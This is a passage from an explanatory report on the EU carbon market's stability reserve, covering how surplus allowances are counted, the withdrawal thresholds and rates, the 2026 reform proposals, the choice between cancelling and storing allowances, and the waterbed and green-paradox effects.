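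The Effort Sharing Regulation causes a smaller error. It sets national emissions targets for sectors outside the carbon market, such as farming. Some governments may meet part of their target by cancelling carbon market allowances that they would otherwise have auctioned, up to 100 million in total between 2021 and 2030. By the end of 2025 they had used about 37 million. No firm can buy or use these allowances, but the law counts them as in circulation. If the TNAC for 2025 had excluded them and included the missing aviation demand, it would have been about 813.5 million, too low to trigger any withdrawal.

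One reason to count the cancelled allowances anyway is that subtracting them from the TNAC would lead the EU to withdraw fewer allowances and auction more, which would undo some or all of the cancellation. The same problem affects voluntary cancellations, which the Commission does subtract. At the level of the 2025 count, buying and cancelling one allowance reduces the next withdrawal by one, so the EU auctions one more. Graichen and colleagues, who want the TNAC to match what the market can use, suggest that the EU examine whether to correct for Effort Sharing as well.

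Even a perfect count would not show why people hold allowances. A million allowances could be a power company's hedge, a fund's bet on higher prices, or leftovers that a steelmaker no longer needs, and the TNAC would be the same. Knowing the owners would help only a little. Banks and investment firms made about 62% of trades by volume in 2025, according to *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026), a report by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. Part of these firms' business is helping others manage price risk. Suppose a bank buys an allowance today and agrees to deliver it to a power company in two years. The registry shows the bank as the owner, even though the bank is holding the allowance for the power company's hedge.

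The TNAC is also not adjusted for the size of the market. The surplus at the end of 2012 equalled about eleven months of emissions. At the end of 2024 the TNAC was a third lower, but emissions had fallen so far that it equalled nearly twelve months of them. The surplus had not shrunk relative to emissions, yet the price had risen from under €5 in 2013 to about €65. One likely reason is that traders in 2024 expected a shortage much sooner, because the EU was now cutting the cap by 4.3% a year instead of 1.74%. The permit price reflects such expectations, but the TNAC does not, because it counts only past supply and demand.

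### What a usable indicator requires

A regulator that wants to copy this design first needs a complete register of permits, anything firms can use in place of a permit, and everyone who can use permits up. Omitting substitutes would make the count too low, and omitting users would make it too high, as happened with the airlines. The same problem could return if the EU and Britain link their carbon markets, which they agreed in May 2025 to work towards. A British factory could then use an EU allowance for emissions that the TNAC does not include. The two sides would have to count both markets together or track the allowances that cross between them.

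The regulator also needs independent checks on how much firms use. If a factory hides 1,000 tonnes of emissions, it keeps 1,000 allowances that it should have surrendered. The TNAC correctly includes those unused allowances, so the EU may withdraw more allowances. It would be treating fraud as a fall in demand, and honest firms would face a tighter market as a result.

Holders can do little to manipulate the TNAC by trading. An allowance counts the same in every account, so selling it to a bank or moving it to a subsidiary doesn't change the total. A firm can lower the total by cancelling allowances, but it loses their full value, and any extra allowances the EU auctions as a result go to the highest bidder. A measure based on firms' stated hedging needs would be much easier to manipulate, as the Commission's experts warned in 2013.

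Governments have more influence over the result. They can raise the count by bringing auctions forward, or lower it by changing the definition, as the aviation proposal would. It therefore helps if one publisher uses a formula set in law and shows every line of the calculation. Outsiders can then repeat the calculation and see whether a change came from the market or from the rules. The publisher also needs a way to correct mistakes. The Commission, for example, formally corrected its notice on the 2021 count within the same year.

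## Setting the intake and release rule: thresholds, rates and worked years

Once the Commission has published the TNAC, the change to the next round of auctions follows by arithmetic. The rule has four cases:

| TNAC | Change to auctions over twelve months from September |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Governments sell fewer allowances, by 24% of the TNAC |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Governments sell fewer allowances, by the TNAC minus 833 million |
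| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | Governments sell an extra 100 million allowances from the reserve |

The two latest counts fall in different rows. The TNAC was 1,148,049,585 at the end of 2024, so the EU withheld 24% of it, or 275,531,900 allowances, between September 2025 and August 2026. At the end of 2025 it was 1,023,494,202, so the EU will withhold the excess over 833,000,000. That is 190,494,202 allowances by August 2027, or about 15.9 million a month. The TNAC fell by 11% between the two counts, and the amount withheld fell by 31%. All nine counts before the 2025 one were above 1,096 million, so the EU is using the subtraction for the first time.

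The European Commission deducts the withheld allowances from the volumes that EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway were going to auction, and from Britain's auction volume for electricity generation in Northern Ireland, in proportion to each country's share of the auctions. Until the end of 2030, those shares exclude the extra allowances that some countries receive for "solidarity and growth". Firms keep the allowances they own and the number of free allowances doesn't change, so governments bear the immediate cost. At the average auction price of early 2026, the 190 million allowances would have brought in about €14 billion, although a smaller supply should raise the price of the allowances governments still sell.

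Using the auctions also limits how much the rule can withdraw, because the EU cannot withhold more allowances than governments were going to sell. Graichen and colleagues at the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, estimate that 405 million allowances for plants will be left to auction between 2036 and 2040 under current law, or 81 million a year. Under the reform that the Commission proposed in July 2026, they estimate 1,172 million, or 234 million a year. A withdrawal as large as the one that ended in August 2026 would exceed a year of these auctions in either case.

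### Where 833 and 400 million came from

In its original January 2014 proposal, the European Commission wrote that it chose the two levels after consulting firms and other interested parties, and that the market had worked "in an orderly manner" between those levels. CAN Europe (2014), a network of environmental groups, noted that the levels were supposed to reflect power companies' hedging. But experts and firms gave the Commission estimates of hedging needs ranging from under 800 million to 1.3 billion allowances, so a figure as exact as 833 million could not have come from those estimates.

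The articles of the draft law contained no explicit upper threshold. They required a withdrawal of 12% of the TNAC each year, unless that came to less than 100 million allowances. Withdrawals therefore begin when the TNAC reaches 100 / 0.12 = 833.3 million. In its earlier design work the Commission had favoured a rate of 10% with the same minimum, which would have put the threshold at 1,000 million. Raising the rate by two percentage points thus lowered the threshold by 167 million, for a reason unrelated to how many allowances power companies need. Even so, 833 million is a defensible level for the stock, since it lies within the range that ENEL's representative had suggested.

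The Commission chose a percentage because removing the whole excess at once would have been too abrupt. When it simulated a reserve that started in 2021 and immediately took in all surplus allowances above 1,000 million, governments had nothing to auction in 2021 and very little in 2022. Withdrawing 10% of the surplus each year was slower but kept the auctions going. A wide gap between the two thresholds also worked better in the simulations, because with a narrow gap the reserve took in allowances and had to release them a few years later.

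Another option was to set the thresholds at 40% and 50% of the cap, so they would fall with it. The Commission preferred fixed numbers, partly for simplicity. It also expected that factories would receive fewer free allowances and might start hedging as power companies do. The market would then need a larger stock of allowances while thresholds tied to the cap were shrinking.

The 400 million figure has no comparable derivation. The release of 100 million was about 5% of yearly emissions at the time, which the Commission thought enough to meet even a sudden, strong rise in demand. The EU did not regard any of these numbers as final. The 2015 decision that created the reserve, reproduced by EU Monitor, requires a review within three years of the reserve's start and every five years after that, with particular attention to the intake rate, the threshold and the size of the release.

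### Removing the jump at 833 million

By the time the reserve began operating in 2019, the EU had doubled the rate to 24%. If a 24% rate applies to everything from 833 million upwards, a single allowance can decide whether the EU withdraws nothing or 200 million. The table compares that design with the current rule, in millions of allowances:

| TNAC | Withdrawal at a flat 24% | Stock left | Withdrawal under the current rule | Stock left |
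|---|---|---|---|---|
| 833 | 0 | 833 | 0 | 833 |
| 834 | 200 | 634 | 1 | 833 |
| 900 | 216 | 684 | 67 | 833 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 760 | 167 | 833 |
| 1,096 | 263 | 833 | 263 | 833 |
| 1,200 | 288 | 912 | 288 | 912 |

The jump takes the stock far below the level the EU treats as acceptable, and it makes supply hard to predict whenever the TNAC is near the threshold. Traders who expected a count of about 833 million would not know whether the coming auctions would be 200 million allowances smaller, and the answer could depend on a few late emissions reports.

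According to ICAP, a 2023 revision introduced the subtraction for stocks just above 833 million. Withdrawing 24% of a stock x leaves 0.76x, which is less than 833 million if x is below 833 / 0.76 = 1,096 million. In that range, the EU withdraws only the excess over 833 million. At 1,096 million both formulas give 263 million, so the withdrawal does not jump when the rule switches to the percentage. With a 12% rate, the switch comes at 833 / 0.88 = 947 million, the figure in the July 2026 proposal.

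The smoother rule is more sensitive to small errors in the count. Between 833 and 1,096 million, every extra allowance in the TNAC reduces the auctions by one, while above that range it reduces them by only 0.24. If the Commission overcounts by 50 million, it withdraws 50 million too many allowances when the true figure is 1,000 million, but only 12 million too many when it is 1,200 million. Removing the jump is worth this added sensitivity, but an accurate count becomes more important as the surplus approaches the threshold.

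### How fast a surplus shrinks, and where it stops

Suppose that governments issue exactly as many new allowances each year as firms use, so that only the reserve changes the surplus. At an intake rate r, a surplus S shrinks to S(1 − r) after one year and S(1 − r)ⁿ after n years. Starting from the 1,750 million allowances that firms and traders carried into 2013, the time to reach 833 million is

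n = ln(833 / 1,750) / ln(1 − r),

which is 5.8 years at 12% and 2.7 years at 24%. At 12%, the surplus is still 924 million after five years. At 24%, it is down to 1,011 million after two.

The actual surplus shrank much more slowly. It stood at 1,655 million at the end of 2018, just before the reserve started, and at 24% a year it should have reached 833 million in about two and a half years. At the end of 2025 it was still 1,023 million. Successive counts triggered the withholding of about 2,350 million allowances from 2019 to 2025, yet the TNAC fell by only 631 million. The difference, about 1,720 million, is new surplus. If emissions had been the same without the withdrawals, the market would have received an average of about 246 million more allowances a year than it used.

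Such an inflow determines where the surplus settles. If the market receives e more allowances a year than it uses, next year's surplus is S + e − rS. The surplus stops changing when the withdrawal rS equals the inflow e, which happens at S = e / r. At a rate of 24%, an excess of 300 million a year therefore leads to a surplus of 1,250 million. From then on the EU withdraws 300 million allowances every year, which stops the surplus from growing but doesn't reduce it as long as the excess continues. Meanwhile the reserve grows by 300 million a year, so a great deal depends on what the EU does with the allowances in it.

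When the excess is small, the surplus settles in the range where the EU withdraws everything above 833 million, and its final level is 833 + e. In millions of allowances:

| Yearly excess | Final surplus, 24% rate | Final surplus, 12% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 883 | 883 |
| 100 | 933 | 933 |
| 200 | 1,033 | 1,667 |
| 300 | 1,250 | 2,500 |

Halving the rate to 12% makes no difference up to an excess of 114 million a year (947 minus 833). Above that level, it soon makes the final surplus much larger.

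For the EU's average yearly excess of 246 million allowances, the current rule gives a final surplus of 1,079 million. The last four counts were between 1,023 and 1,148 million. The match is partly luck, because the yearly excess ranged from about 50 million in 2022 to 570 million in 2020, when the pandemic coincided with the late British allowances. But the calculation helps explain why the TNAC was still above the threshold after seven years of large withdrawals.

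### The changes proposed for 2028

The July 2026 proposal would lower the intake rate to 12% from 2028 and apply it whenever the count of allowances in circulation is at least 947 million. Based on the 2024 count, the EU would have withdrawn 138 million allowances instead of 276 million. Based on the 2025 count, the figure would have been 123 million instead of 190 million. These figures leave out the proposed correction for past aviation demand, which would reduce the withdrawals further.

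The proposal would also smooth the release of allowances, which still jumps from zero to 100 million when the TNAC falls below 400 million. From 2028, the EU would release the difference between 400 million and the TNAC, up to 100 million. At a TNAC of 350 million, for example, it would release 50 million.

From 2029 all these levels would fall by 4% a year. An annex to the law would contain the exact values. Taking 4% off the previous year's level each time gives approximately the following, in millions of allowances:

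| | 2028 | 2029 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw 12% of the TNAC above | 947 | 909 | 712 | 580 |
| Withdraw only the excess above | 833 | 800 | 626 | 510 |
| Release the shortfall below | 400 | 384 | 301 | 245 |
| Release the maximum below | 300 | 288 | 225 | 184 |
| Maximum release | 100 | 96 | 75 | 61 |

The proposal keeps an asymmetry in the rule: withdrawals grow with the surplus, but the maximum release does not grow with the shortage. Suppose that firms use 150 million more allowances a year than governments issue and that the stock has dropped to 400 million. With a release of 100 million a year, the stock still shrinks by 50 million a year, and at that rate it runs out after eight years. The reserve held 400 million allowances at the start of 2026, enough for four such releases. The EU has not yet tested this part of the rule, because no count has come close to 400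 million.

The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) says the changes are needed to fit the reserve to a smaller market, keep enough allowances available for trading and make supply more predictable. It acknowledges that the lower rate will let more allowances stay in the market for longer. The summary in the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve* (2026) adds the aim of keeping price movements smooth as the market shrinks.

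The case for lower thresholds is clear, because a stock of 833 million allowances was less than half of a year's cap in 2019 but would be more than a year's cap in the 2030s. The case for the lower rate is less clear. ICAP explains that spreading withdrawals over a longer period suits a market in which allowances are becoming scarcer. This argument is good if the surplus is about to disappear anyway, because large withdrawals based on old counts could then remove too many allowances. If the surplus persists, however, the lower rate leaves more of it in the market.

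### Would a surplus persist?

The climate think tank Sandbag counts the new reserve rules among three parts of the reform that would significantly affect the balance of supply and demand. In Sandbag's *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026), the other two are a higher cap and extra allowances to pay for carbon removals, meaning projects that take CO2 out of the air and store it. All three also appear in the Öko-Institut's estimate for 2031 to 2040:

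| Source of allowances, 2031–2040 | Millions |
|---|---|
| Cap under current law | 3,500 |
| Slower reduction of the cap | 1,600 |
| Allowances sold to pay for carbon removals | 250 |
| Surplus held by firms and traders at the end of 2030 | 600 |
| Allowances in the reserve | 1,000 |
| Allowances sold to fund early industrial projects | 400 |
| Total, rounded | 7,300 |
| Emissions on a path that meets the 2040 target | 5,400 |

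Supply would exceed emissions by 35%. Graichen and colleagues warn that this could lower the carbon price and endanger the target for 2040. However, the 35% includes the 1,000 million allowances in the reserve, which the EU would release only if the market ran short. Without them the excess is about 17%. The emissions figure is also based on the EU meeting its target, not on a forecast. Firms facing a low price might emit more and use up some of the surplus. The final surplus would then be smaller, but only because the cap had failed to keep emissions on the target path.

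In the institute's model, the reserve would hold about 1,300 million allowances at the end of 2040, keeping roughly two thirds of the unused allowances off the market. Firms and traders would hold the other 600 million or so, which is still about twice that year's cap. The institute puts that cap at 302 million for the 27 EU countries.

One reason is that the thresholds would not fall fast enough. The cap for those countries would fall from 826 million in 2030 to 302 million in 2040, or nearly 10% a year, while the thresholds would fall by 4% a year. The cap was about 125% above the threshold for withdrawals in 2019. It would be about 10% above it in 2030 and about 40% below it in 2040. Whether a 4% annual decline is too slow depends on how much hedging the market will need by then, which is as uncertain now as it was in 2013.

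The lower intake rate, by contrast, hardly matters in the institute's main scenario. The surplus stays above 600 million throughout and exceeds the declining threshold from 2033, but mostly by so little that the EU would withdraw the whole excess at either the lower rate or the current 24%. Keeping today's fixed thresholds as well would matter more, because a surplus of 600 or 700 million is below 833 million and would trigger no withdrawal. The proposed declining threshold therefore makes the reserve stricter.

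The brief objects to the 12% rate because emissions may turn out lower than expected, as they have in earlier trading periods. This is the stronger argument against the change, because a standing rule is most useful when the forecast behind the cap is wrong, and that is when the rate matters. With an unexpected excess of 200 million allowances a year and the 2028 thresholds, the surplus would settle at 1,667 million under the 12% rate instead of 1,033 million. As the thresholds fall, the rate would start to matter at smaller excesses. The EU would withdraw an annual excess of up to 114 million allowances in full in 2028, but only up to 70 million by 2040.

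Graichen and colleagues welcome most of the other changes to the reserve, including the gradual release and the declining thresholds. They oppose the Commission's separate proposal, from April 2026, to stop cancelling allowances in the reserve.

### What an optimal rule might look like

The EU arrived at its thresholds through consultation and rounding. Aïd, Cannerozzi and Ferrari (2026), in *A Stationary Mean-Field Model for Carbon Market Stability Reserve*, instead calculate which rule would be best for a regulator with stated goals. They describe the stock of allowances, X, by the equation

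dX = −δX dt + σ dW + releases − withdrawals.

Without intervention, the stock of allowances drifts towards zero at a rate δ as firms use them up, while random shocks of size σ push it up or down. The economy switches unpredictably between booms, when the stock runs down faster, and slumps, when it runs down more slowly.

The regulator wants to minimise the long-run average of

ρX + φ(X − θ)² + ψ(θ − 0.5)²

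plus a cost of €10 for every allowance moved. Here θ is the average stock in the long run, and stocks are in billions of allowances. The first term penalises a large surplus, the second penalises swings around the average, and the third penalises an average that differs from 500 million, roughly the power sector's yearly emissions. The model is "mean-field" because the cost depends on the average θ, which itself results from the rule that the regulator chooses. The regulator has no goal for the carbon price, and the reserve can never run out.

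The best rule keeps the stock of allowances within a band. The regulator releases allowances when the stock falls to 230 million and withdraws them when it rises to 765 million in a boom or 760 million in a slump. Between the limits it does nothing, and at either limit it moves only enough allowances to keep the stock within the band. The EU's rule already works this way just above 833 million, and the proposed release would do the same just below 400 million.

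The result supports a band with smooth edges, but it does not settle whether a rate of 12% or 24% is better. In the model, every allowance costs the same €10 to move, so the regulator gains nothing by spreading a large withdrawal over several years. A gradual rule could be better if large withdrawals disrupted the auctions disproportionately, as the Commission feared in 2014. The model's regulator also sees the stock at every moment and acts at once, whereas the EU's withdrawals lag the count by 8 to 20 months. The model's target stays fixed at 500 million, while the EU market is shrinking.

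The thresholds are close to the EU's, but Aïd and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the match. They chose the numbers in the model for plausible orders of magnitude and did not fit them closely to EU data. They found that the width of the band depends most on the size of the shocks, which they deliberately set high, at 500 million allowances for a typical year. The yearly changes in the TNAC since 2016 have a standard deviation of only about 160 million, and adding back the withdrawals gives a similar figure. Shocks of that size would make the best band narrower, so a more closely calibrated model might not match the EU's thresholds.

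A more robust finding is that, in Aïd and colleagues' model at least, a regulator loses almost nothing by ignoring the business cycle and looking only at the stock of allowances. They compared the best rule, which has separate limits for booms and slumps, with a simpler one that uses the same limits throughout. The average shortfall below the 500 million target differed by less than 1.8%, and the number of allowances by less than 0.6%. The simpler rule also avoids arguments over whether a recession has begun.

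## Deciding what becomes of withdrawn allowances: return, storage or cancellation

The intake rule determines how many allowances the EU holds back from auction each year. The EU can then auction them on a fixed date, store them until the market runs short, or cancel them, and this choice decides whether the withdrawal lowers total emissions or only delays them. Backloading came with a return date, the reserve created in 2015 stored allowances, and since 2023 the EU has cancelled most of what it withdraws.

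### What each choice does to total emissions

In the two-period example used earlier for backloading, the government issues 200 permits in all, and firms plan to save 40 of them from the first period for the second. The government then withholds 20 permits in the first period.

| What happens to the 20 permits | Permits available over both periods | Price in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The government returns them in period 2 | 200 | €10 |
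| It stores them and releases them only if firms run short | 180 to 200 | €10 to €15 |
| It cancels them | 180 | €15 |

With storage, total emissions depend on demand. If firms run short in the second period, the government releases all 20 permits and total emissions are 200 tonnes, the same as if it had never withheld any. If a recession keeps demand low, the permits stay in the reserve and firms emit less. That reduction is provisional, because a later government can still auction the permits. Today's permit price depends on how likely traders think such an auction is.

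Cancellation lowers the cap itself from 200 to 180, whatever happens to demand. The total that firms can ever emit becomes

allowances issued − allowances cancelled,

and under the EU's rule the second number depends on how many allowances firms leave unused. In an ordinary trading system, the legislature fixes the quantity of emissions and the market sets the price. With automatic cancellation, the legislature fixes a maximum and a formula for reducing it, and the firms' own behaviour settles the final quantity. Economists call this an endogenous cap.

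For example, emissions from plants outside Britain fell by 162 million tonnes in 2020, during the pandemic. Under a fixed cap, firms could have used the spare allowances to emit the same amount later. Instead, the EU withdrew 24% of the surplus after each of the next four counts, which is enough to remove about two thirds of any extra stock. By January 2026 it had cancelled the allowances it withdrew. About 108 million of the 162 million spare allowances have therefore been permanently removed, leaving aside any extra emissions that a lower price encouraged. The recession after 2008 also left firms with spare allowances, but at that time no rule reduced the cap in response.

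Cancellation also makes the governments' loss of auction revenue permanent, whereas they could still sell stored allowances later.

### The limit on the reserve

The EU doesn't cancel an allowance at the moment it withdraws it. It limits how many allowances the reserve may hold, and it declares everything above the limit invalid. So far it has done this once a year, on 1 January. Lawmakers have agreed on three versions of the limit:

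| Agreed in | Applies from | Most that the reserve may hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2023 | As many allowances as governments auctioned in the previous year |
| 2023 | 2024 | 400 million |
| 2026 | The day the new decision enters into force | 700 million |

Under the first version, withholding one more allowance from auction could lead the EU to cancel two more. Suppose governments auction 500 million allowances in a year, which sets the limit at 500 million, and the reserve holds 900 million at the end of the year. The EU then cancels the 400 million above the limit. If it had withheld another 100 million from that year's auctions, the reserve would hold 1,000 million, the limit would be 400 million, and the EU would cancel 600 million. The limit also changed every year. According to the European Commission, lawmakers switched to a fixed number to make the size of the reserve predictable.

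These are the cancellations so far, in millions of allowances:

| Date | In the reserve beforehand | Limit | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2023 | 3,001 | 486 | 2,515 |
| 1 January 2024 | about 809 | 400 | about 409 |
| 1 January 2025 | 671 | 400 | 271 |
| 1 January 2026 | 670 | 400 | 270 |
| Total | | | about 3,464 |

The figure for 2024 is calculated from the reserve's opening balance and the withdrawals during 2023, assuming nothing else entered or left. The first three cancellations add up to 3,194 million allowances. That matches the Commission's total of 3.2 billion by the end of 2024, if that total includes the batch of 1 January 2025. All four cancellations add up to nearly three times the cap for 2026.

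By the end of 2024, 3.6 billion allowances had entered the reserve, 900 million of them from backloading. The other 2.7 billion came from auctions and from allowances that the EU had set aside for factories in the third phase but never handed out. The Commission compares these amounts with the historical surplus of 917 million and concludes that cancellation has served its purpose. But the market kept receiving more allowances than it used after 2019, so a large part of the cancellations offset new surplus. Offsetting new surplus remains a reason to cancel allowances even after the old surplus is gone.

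Since 2024 the reserve has also started each year exactly at its limit, so every allowance added during the year has led to the cancellation of one the following January. In effect, the intake rule has cancelled allowances with a delay of up to a year.

### The allowances withdrawn in 2026

In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop invalidation altogether. Parliament and the Council kept it but agreed on 20 October to raise the limit to 700 million, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reported, and Parliament approved the deal on 24 November. The change matters at once for the allowances that the EU withdrew in 2026:

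| | Millions of allowances |
|---|---|
| In the reserve on 1 January 2026 | 400.0 |
| Withheld from January to August, based on the count for 2024 | 183.7 |
| Withheld from September to December, based on the count for 2025 | 63.5 |
| In the reserve at the end of 2026 | 647.2 |

The EU would cancel 247 million allowances on 1 January 2027 under the old limit, but it cancels none under the new limit of 700 million because the reserve holds only 647 million. Those 247 million allowances are worth about €18.6 billion at the average auction price of early 2026.

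The new decision enters into force on the third day after its publication, and the 400 million limit applies until then, according to Votemap's web page on the vote, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. If the decision is in force when the EU next applies the limit in January, all the allowances withdrawn during 2026 should stay valid. If it takes effect later, the EU would already have cancelled 247 million of them.

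The old rule could be read more strictly, because the European Commission describes allowances above 400 million as "no longer valid". This could mean that an allowance becomes invalid as soon as it enters a full reserve, in which case most of the 2026 intake would already be invalid before the new limit applies. But the Commission's practice supports the more generous reading, because it lets the reserve grow during the year and reports a single invalidation on 1 January.

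In June a senior Commission official therefore urged Parliament to approve a larger reserve quickly so that the allowances would not be cancelled, according to Carbon Pulse's *Senior EU Commission official urges Parliament to swiftly adopt ETS market stability* (2026). MLex's *European Parliament environment committee backs expanded carbon market reserve* (2026) reported that Parliament's environment committee preferred a limit of 650 million from March 2027. Under that plan, the EU would still have cancelled the 247 million in January, and then begun adding allowances up to the new limit.

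The start date has a lasting effect only if the surplus soon disappears. If withdrawals continue, the reserve fills up to the new limit either way, and a late start changes only which allowances the EU cancels. If withdrawals stop before the reserve reaches that limit, the allowances cancelled in January are not replaced.

The reserve will probably be full again quite soon. Based on the count for 2025, the EU must withhold another 127 million allowances between January and August 2027, which would bring the reserve to 774 million. Even if the next count triggers no withdrawal, the EU would have to cancel about 74 million in January 2028. Under the old limit, it would have cancelled 247 million in 2027 and 127 million in 2028, a total of 374 million. The new limit therefore reduces cancellations by 300 million allowances once, after which cancellation continues as before.

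### The waterbed effect

Suppose a government closes a coal plant that emits a million tonnes a year. The owner needs a million fewer allowances, which lowers the price a little. Under a fixed cap, other firms buy those allowances and emit the million tonnes instead, this year or later. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another. Coal phase-outs and wind power subsidies may be useful for other reasons, but they do not reduce total emissions under a fixed and binding cap.

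*New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* (Perino, 2018) explains how cancellation changes this. If nobody uses the allowances that the coal plant no longer needs, the surplus grows and the EU withdraws more allowances from the auctions. If the reserve is above its limit, the EU cancels them, so part of the million tonnes is never emitted.

The share of extra banked allowances that the EU withdraws depends on the size of the surplus and on how long those allowances stay banked. At an intake rate r, that share is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ after n yearly rounds. The table leaves out the delay between counting the surplus and withdrawing allowances, and its 12% column uses the rate proposed for 2028 onward.

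| Years in the bank | Large surplus, 24% rate | Large surplus, 12% rate | Surplus in the range where the EU withdraws everything above 833 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 12% | 100% |
| 3 | 56% | 32% | 100% |
| 5 | 75% | 47% | 100% |

When the surplus is below 833 million allowances, the share is zero and the waterbed effect returns in full, which is why Perino called the puncture temporary. An allowance freed by saving a tonne early, while the surplus is large, can be subject to several rounds of withdrawals, but one freed just before the surplus drops below the threshold is subject to few or none.

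The count for 2025 was in the range where the EU withdraws the whole excess, so saving an extra tonne that year led the EU to withdraw one more allowance. Under the new limit, that allowance will not become invalid in January 2027. It should lead to one more cancellation in January 2028, because the reserve is on course to exceed 700 million by then. If the EU raised the limit again before then, the allowance would stay in the reserve, and another firm could use it once the EU released it. The coal plant's closure would then have changed only the timing of emissions, with the waterbed effect delayed by a decade or so.

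These percentages also assume that other firms don't react. But a fall in demand lowers the allowance price, so other firms emit more and save fewer of the spare allowances, and fewer then enter the reserve.

### How an announced policy can raise emissions

*An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox* (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2021) showed that the same reaction can make a climate policy increase total emissions if the policy is announced now but reduces demand much later. The term "green paradox" comes from an older argument that owners of oil and coal may sell faster if they expect strict climate policy later.

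Suppose a government announces today that it will ban coal power in 15 years. Traders expect fewer buyers and lower prices after the ban. Because firms can bank allowances, today's price falls too, so firms emit more now and save fewer allowances. The surplus shrinks, and the EU withdraws and cancels less. By the time the ban frees up allowances, the surplus may be so small that the EU is no longer withdrawing any, and firms can use all the allowances the ban freed.

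Adding cancellation to the two-period example shows its effect. The government plans to issue 100 permits in each period. At a price of zero, firms would emit 80 tonnes in the first period and 150 in the second, and they cut two tonnes for every €1 of the price. After the first period, the government cancels second-period permits equal to a quarter of the number firms have saved. Firms know the rule. The government can also introduce a policy that removes 14 tonnes of demand in either the first period or the second.

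| | No policy | Demand falls in period 1 | Demand falls in period 2, announced in advance | Demand falls in period 2, as a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in periods 1 and 2 | €10, €10 | €7, €7 | €6, €6 | €10, €3 |
| Emissions in period 1 | 60 | 52 | 68 | 60 |
| Permits saved | 40 | 48 | 32 | 40 |
| Permits cancelled | 10 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Emissions in period 2 | 130 | 136 | 124 | 130 |
| Total emissions | 190 | 188 | 192 | 190 |

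The immediate policy removes 14 tonnes of demand but reduces total emissions by only two tonnes. The lower price leads other firms to emit six tonnes more in the first period, so firms save eight extra permits instead of 14, and the government cancels a quarter of those eight. The announced policy removes just as much demand but raises total emissions by two tonnes. If the same policy comes as a surprise, firms have already saved their permits, so total emissions don't change.

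The result holds only under several conditions. Traders must believe the announcement and care about prices many years ahead. Firms must still hold banked allowances when demand falls, because if they have already used them up, a lower price in later years cannot lower the price today. Most of the fall in demand must come after the EU has stopped withdrawing allowances, since otherwise later withdrawals make up for some of the lost ones. The reserve must also be at its limit, or on the way there, because otherwise a smaller intake only means that the EU stores fewer allowances.

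The first of these conditions is the most doubtful. The price drop after the backloading vote of April 2013 suggests that at least some traders cared mostly about the next few years. If so, a coal ban 15 years away should move today's price less than in a model where everyone plans perfectly. The effect would be smaller but in the same direction. However, at the current surplus, each allowance that firms don't save reduces the withdrawal by a whole allowance, rather than by a quarter as in the example, which makes the effect larger.

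Governments can avoid the problem by cancelling allowances of their own to match the policy. In the example, if the government announces the policy together with a cut of 14 permits in the second period, the price stays at €10. Firms save 40 permits as before, the rule cancels ten, and total emissions are 176 tonnes, a reduction of exactly 14. EU law allows governments to do this when they close power plants. Germany held back 514,000 allowances from auction after plant closures in 2023, according to the Commission. That is a tiny amount, but the method works for any closure if the government matches the tonnes saved year by year.

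The example takes the planned cap as given, but lawmakers keep changing it, and countries that have already closed their coal plants have less reason to ask for a looser one. According to Sandbag's *EU ETS Reform* (2026), the French environment minister wanted in March 2026 to stretch the supply of allowances so that it would run out in 2050 instead of 2040, and Poland agreed. If a coal ban prevents even one such loosening, it could avoid far more emissions than it adds through smaller cancellations. Matching cancellations are still the safer remedy, because nobody can calculate this political effect in advance and a government that relies on it depends on the decisions of later politicians.

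### How much to store for the 2030s

The Commission argued for ending invalidation because the market will need the allowances later. If the cap keeps falling at its current rate, the EU will issue its last new allowances around 2039. CE Delft's *Revision of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* (2026) projects that the market will be tight enough for the reserve to start releasing allowances in about 2035. At the current maximum of 100 million a year, a reserve of 400 million would be empty after the release for 2038, while one of 700 million would last until 2041. According to Votemap, the text that Parliament adopted gives a similar reason for the new limit, citing possible shortages in the late 2030s and early 2040s.

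Storage can also be defended as fair, at least between years. The EU withdraws allowances when firms have too many, so it seems reasonable to keep enough to help them when they have too few. With cancellation above a low limit, the reserve can take in billions of allowances over time but return only a few hundred million. In the Commission's public consultation, more respondents considered raising the 400 million limit important than any other change to the reserve.

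The Commission was less convincing about the effect on prices. Its *Questions and Answers on the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* states that the proposal has no immediate impact on the market balance, since the EU would release stored allowances only if the market became tight or prices rose excessively. That is correct for the number of allowances on sale this year. But the proposal warns that continued invalidation would lead to higher prices "both today and in the future". If that is true, ending invalidation must make today's price lower than it would otherwise be, even before the EU releases any allowances. Lower prices were part of the proposal's appeal, because EU leaders had complained in March about the cost of energy. The Commission made the proposal without a separate impact assessment and relied on the analysis for its wider July reform, which it had not yet published.

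Environmental groups objected that the EU was preparing for the wrong problem. Carbon Market Watch's *Shooting blanks* (2026) describes the market as structurally oversupplied and the feared shortage as hypothetical so far. The group considers cancellation the main source of the reserve's power, whereas the Commission argues that storing more allowances would give the reserve more "firepower" for future releases. Both are right, because cancellation is better for removing a lasting surplus and storage is better for relieving a shortage.

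Oeko-Institut's *Getting the balance right* raises a more practical objection. It advises the EU to decide on invalidation together with the rest of the reform, because several changes that each add supply could jointly weaken the carbon price and endanger the 2040 climate target. The July proposal supports this concern. According to ICAP, it would slow the yearly reduction of the cap from 4.4% to 3.7% in 2031 and 1.7% in 2036, so the EU would keep issuing new allowances into the 2040s. This would remove much of the shortage that the larger reserve was supposed to relieve. Graichen and colleagues expect the slower decline to add 1,600 million allowances by 2040, more than five times what the higher limit saves.

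In the main scenario, in which emissions meet the 2040 target, the EU would not release any allowances from the reserve up to that year. If emissions are higher, firms could run short of allowances. Releasing the stored ones would then hold down the price, but it would also allow up to 300 million tonnes of emissions that cancellation would have ruled out.

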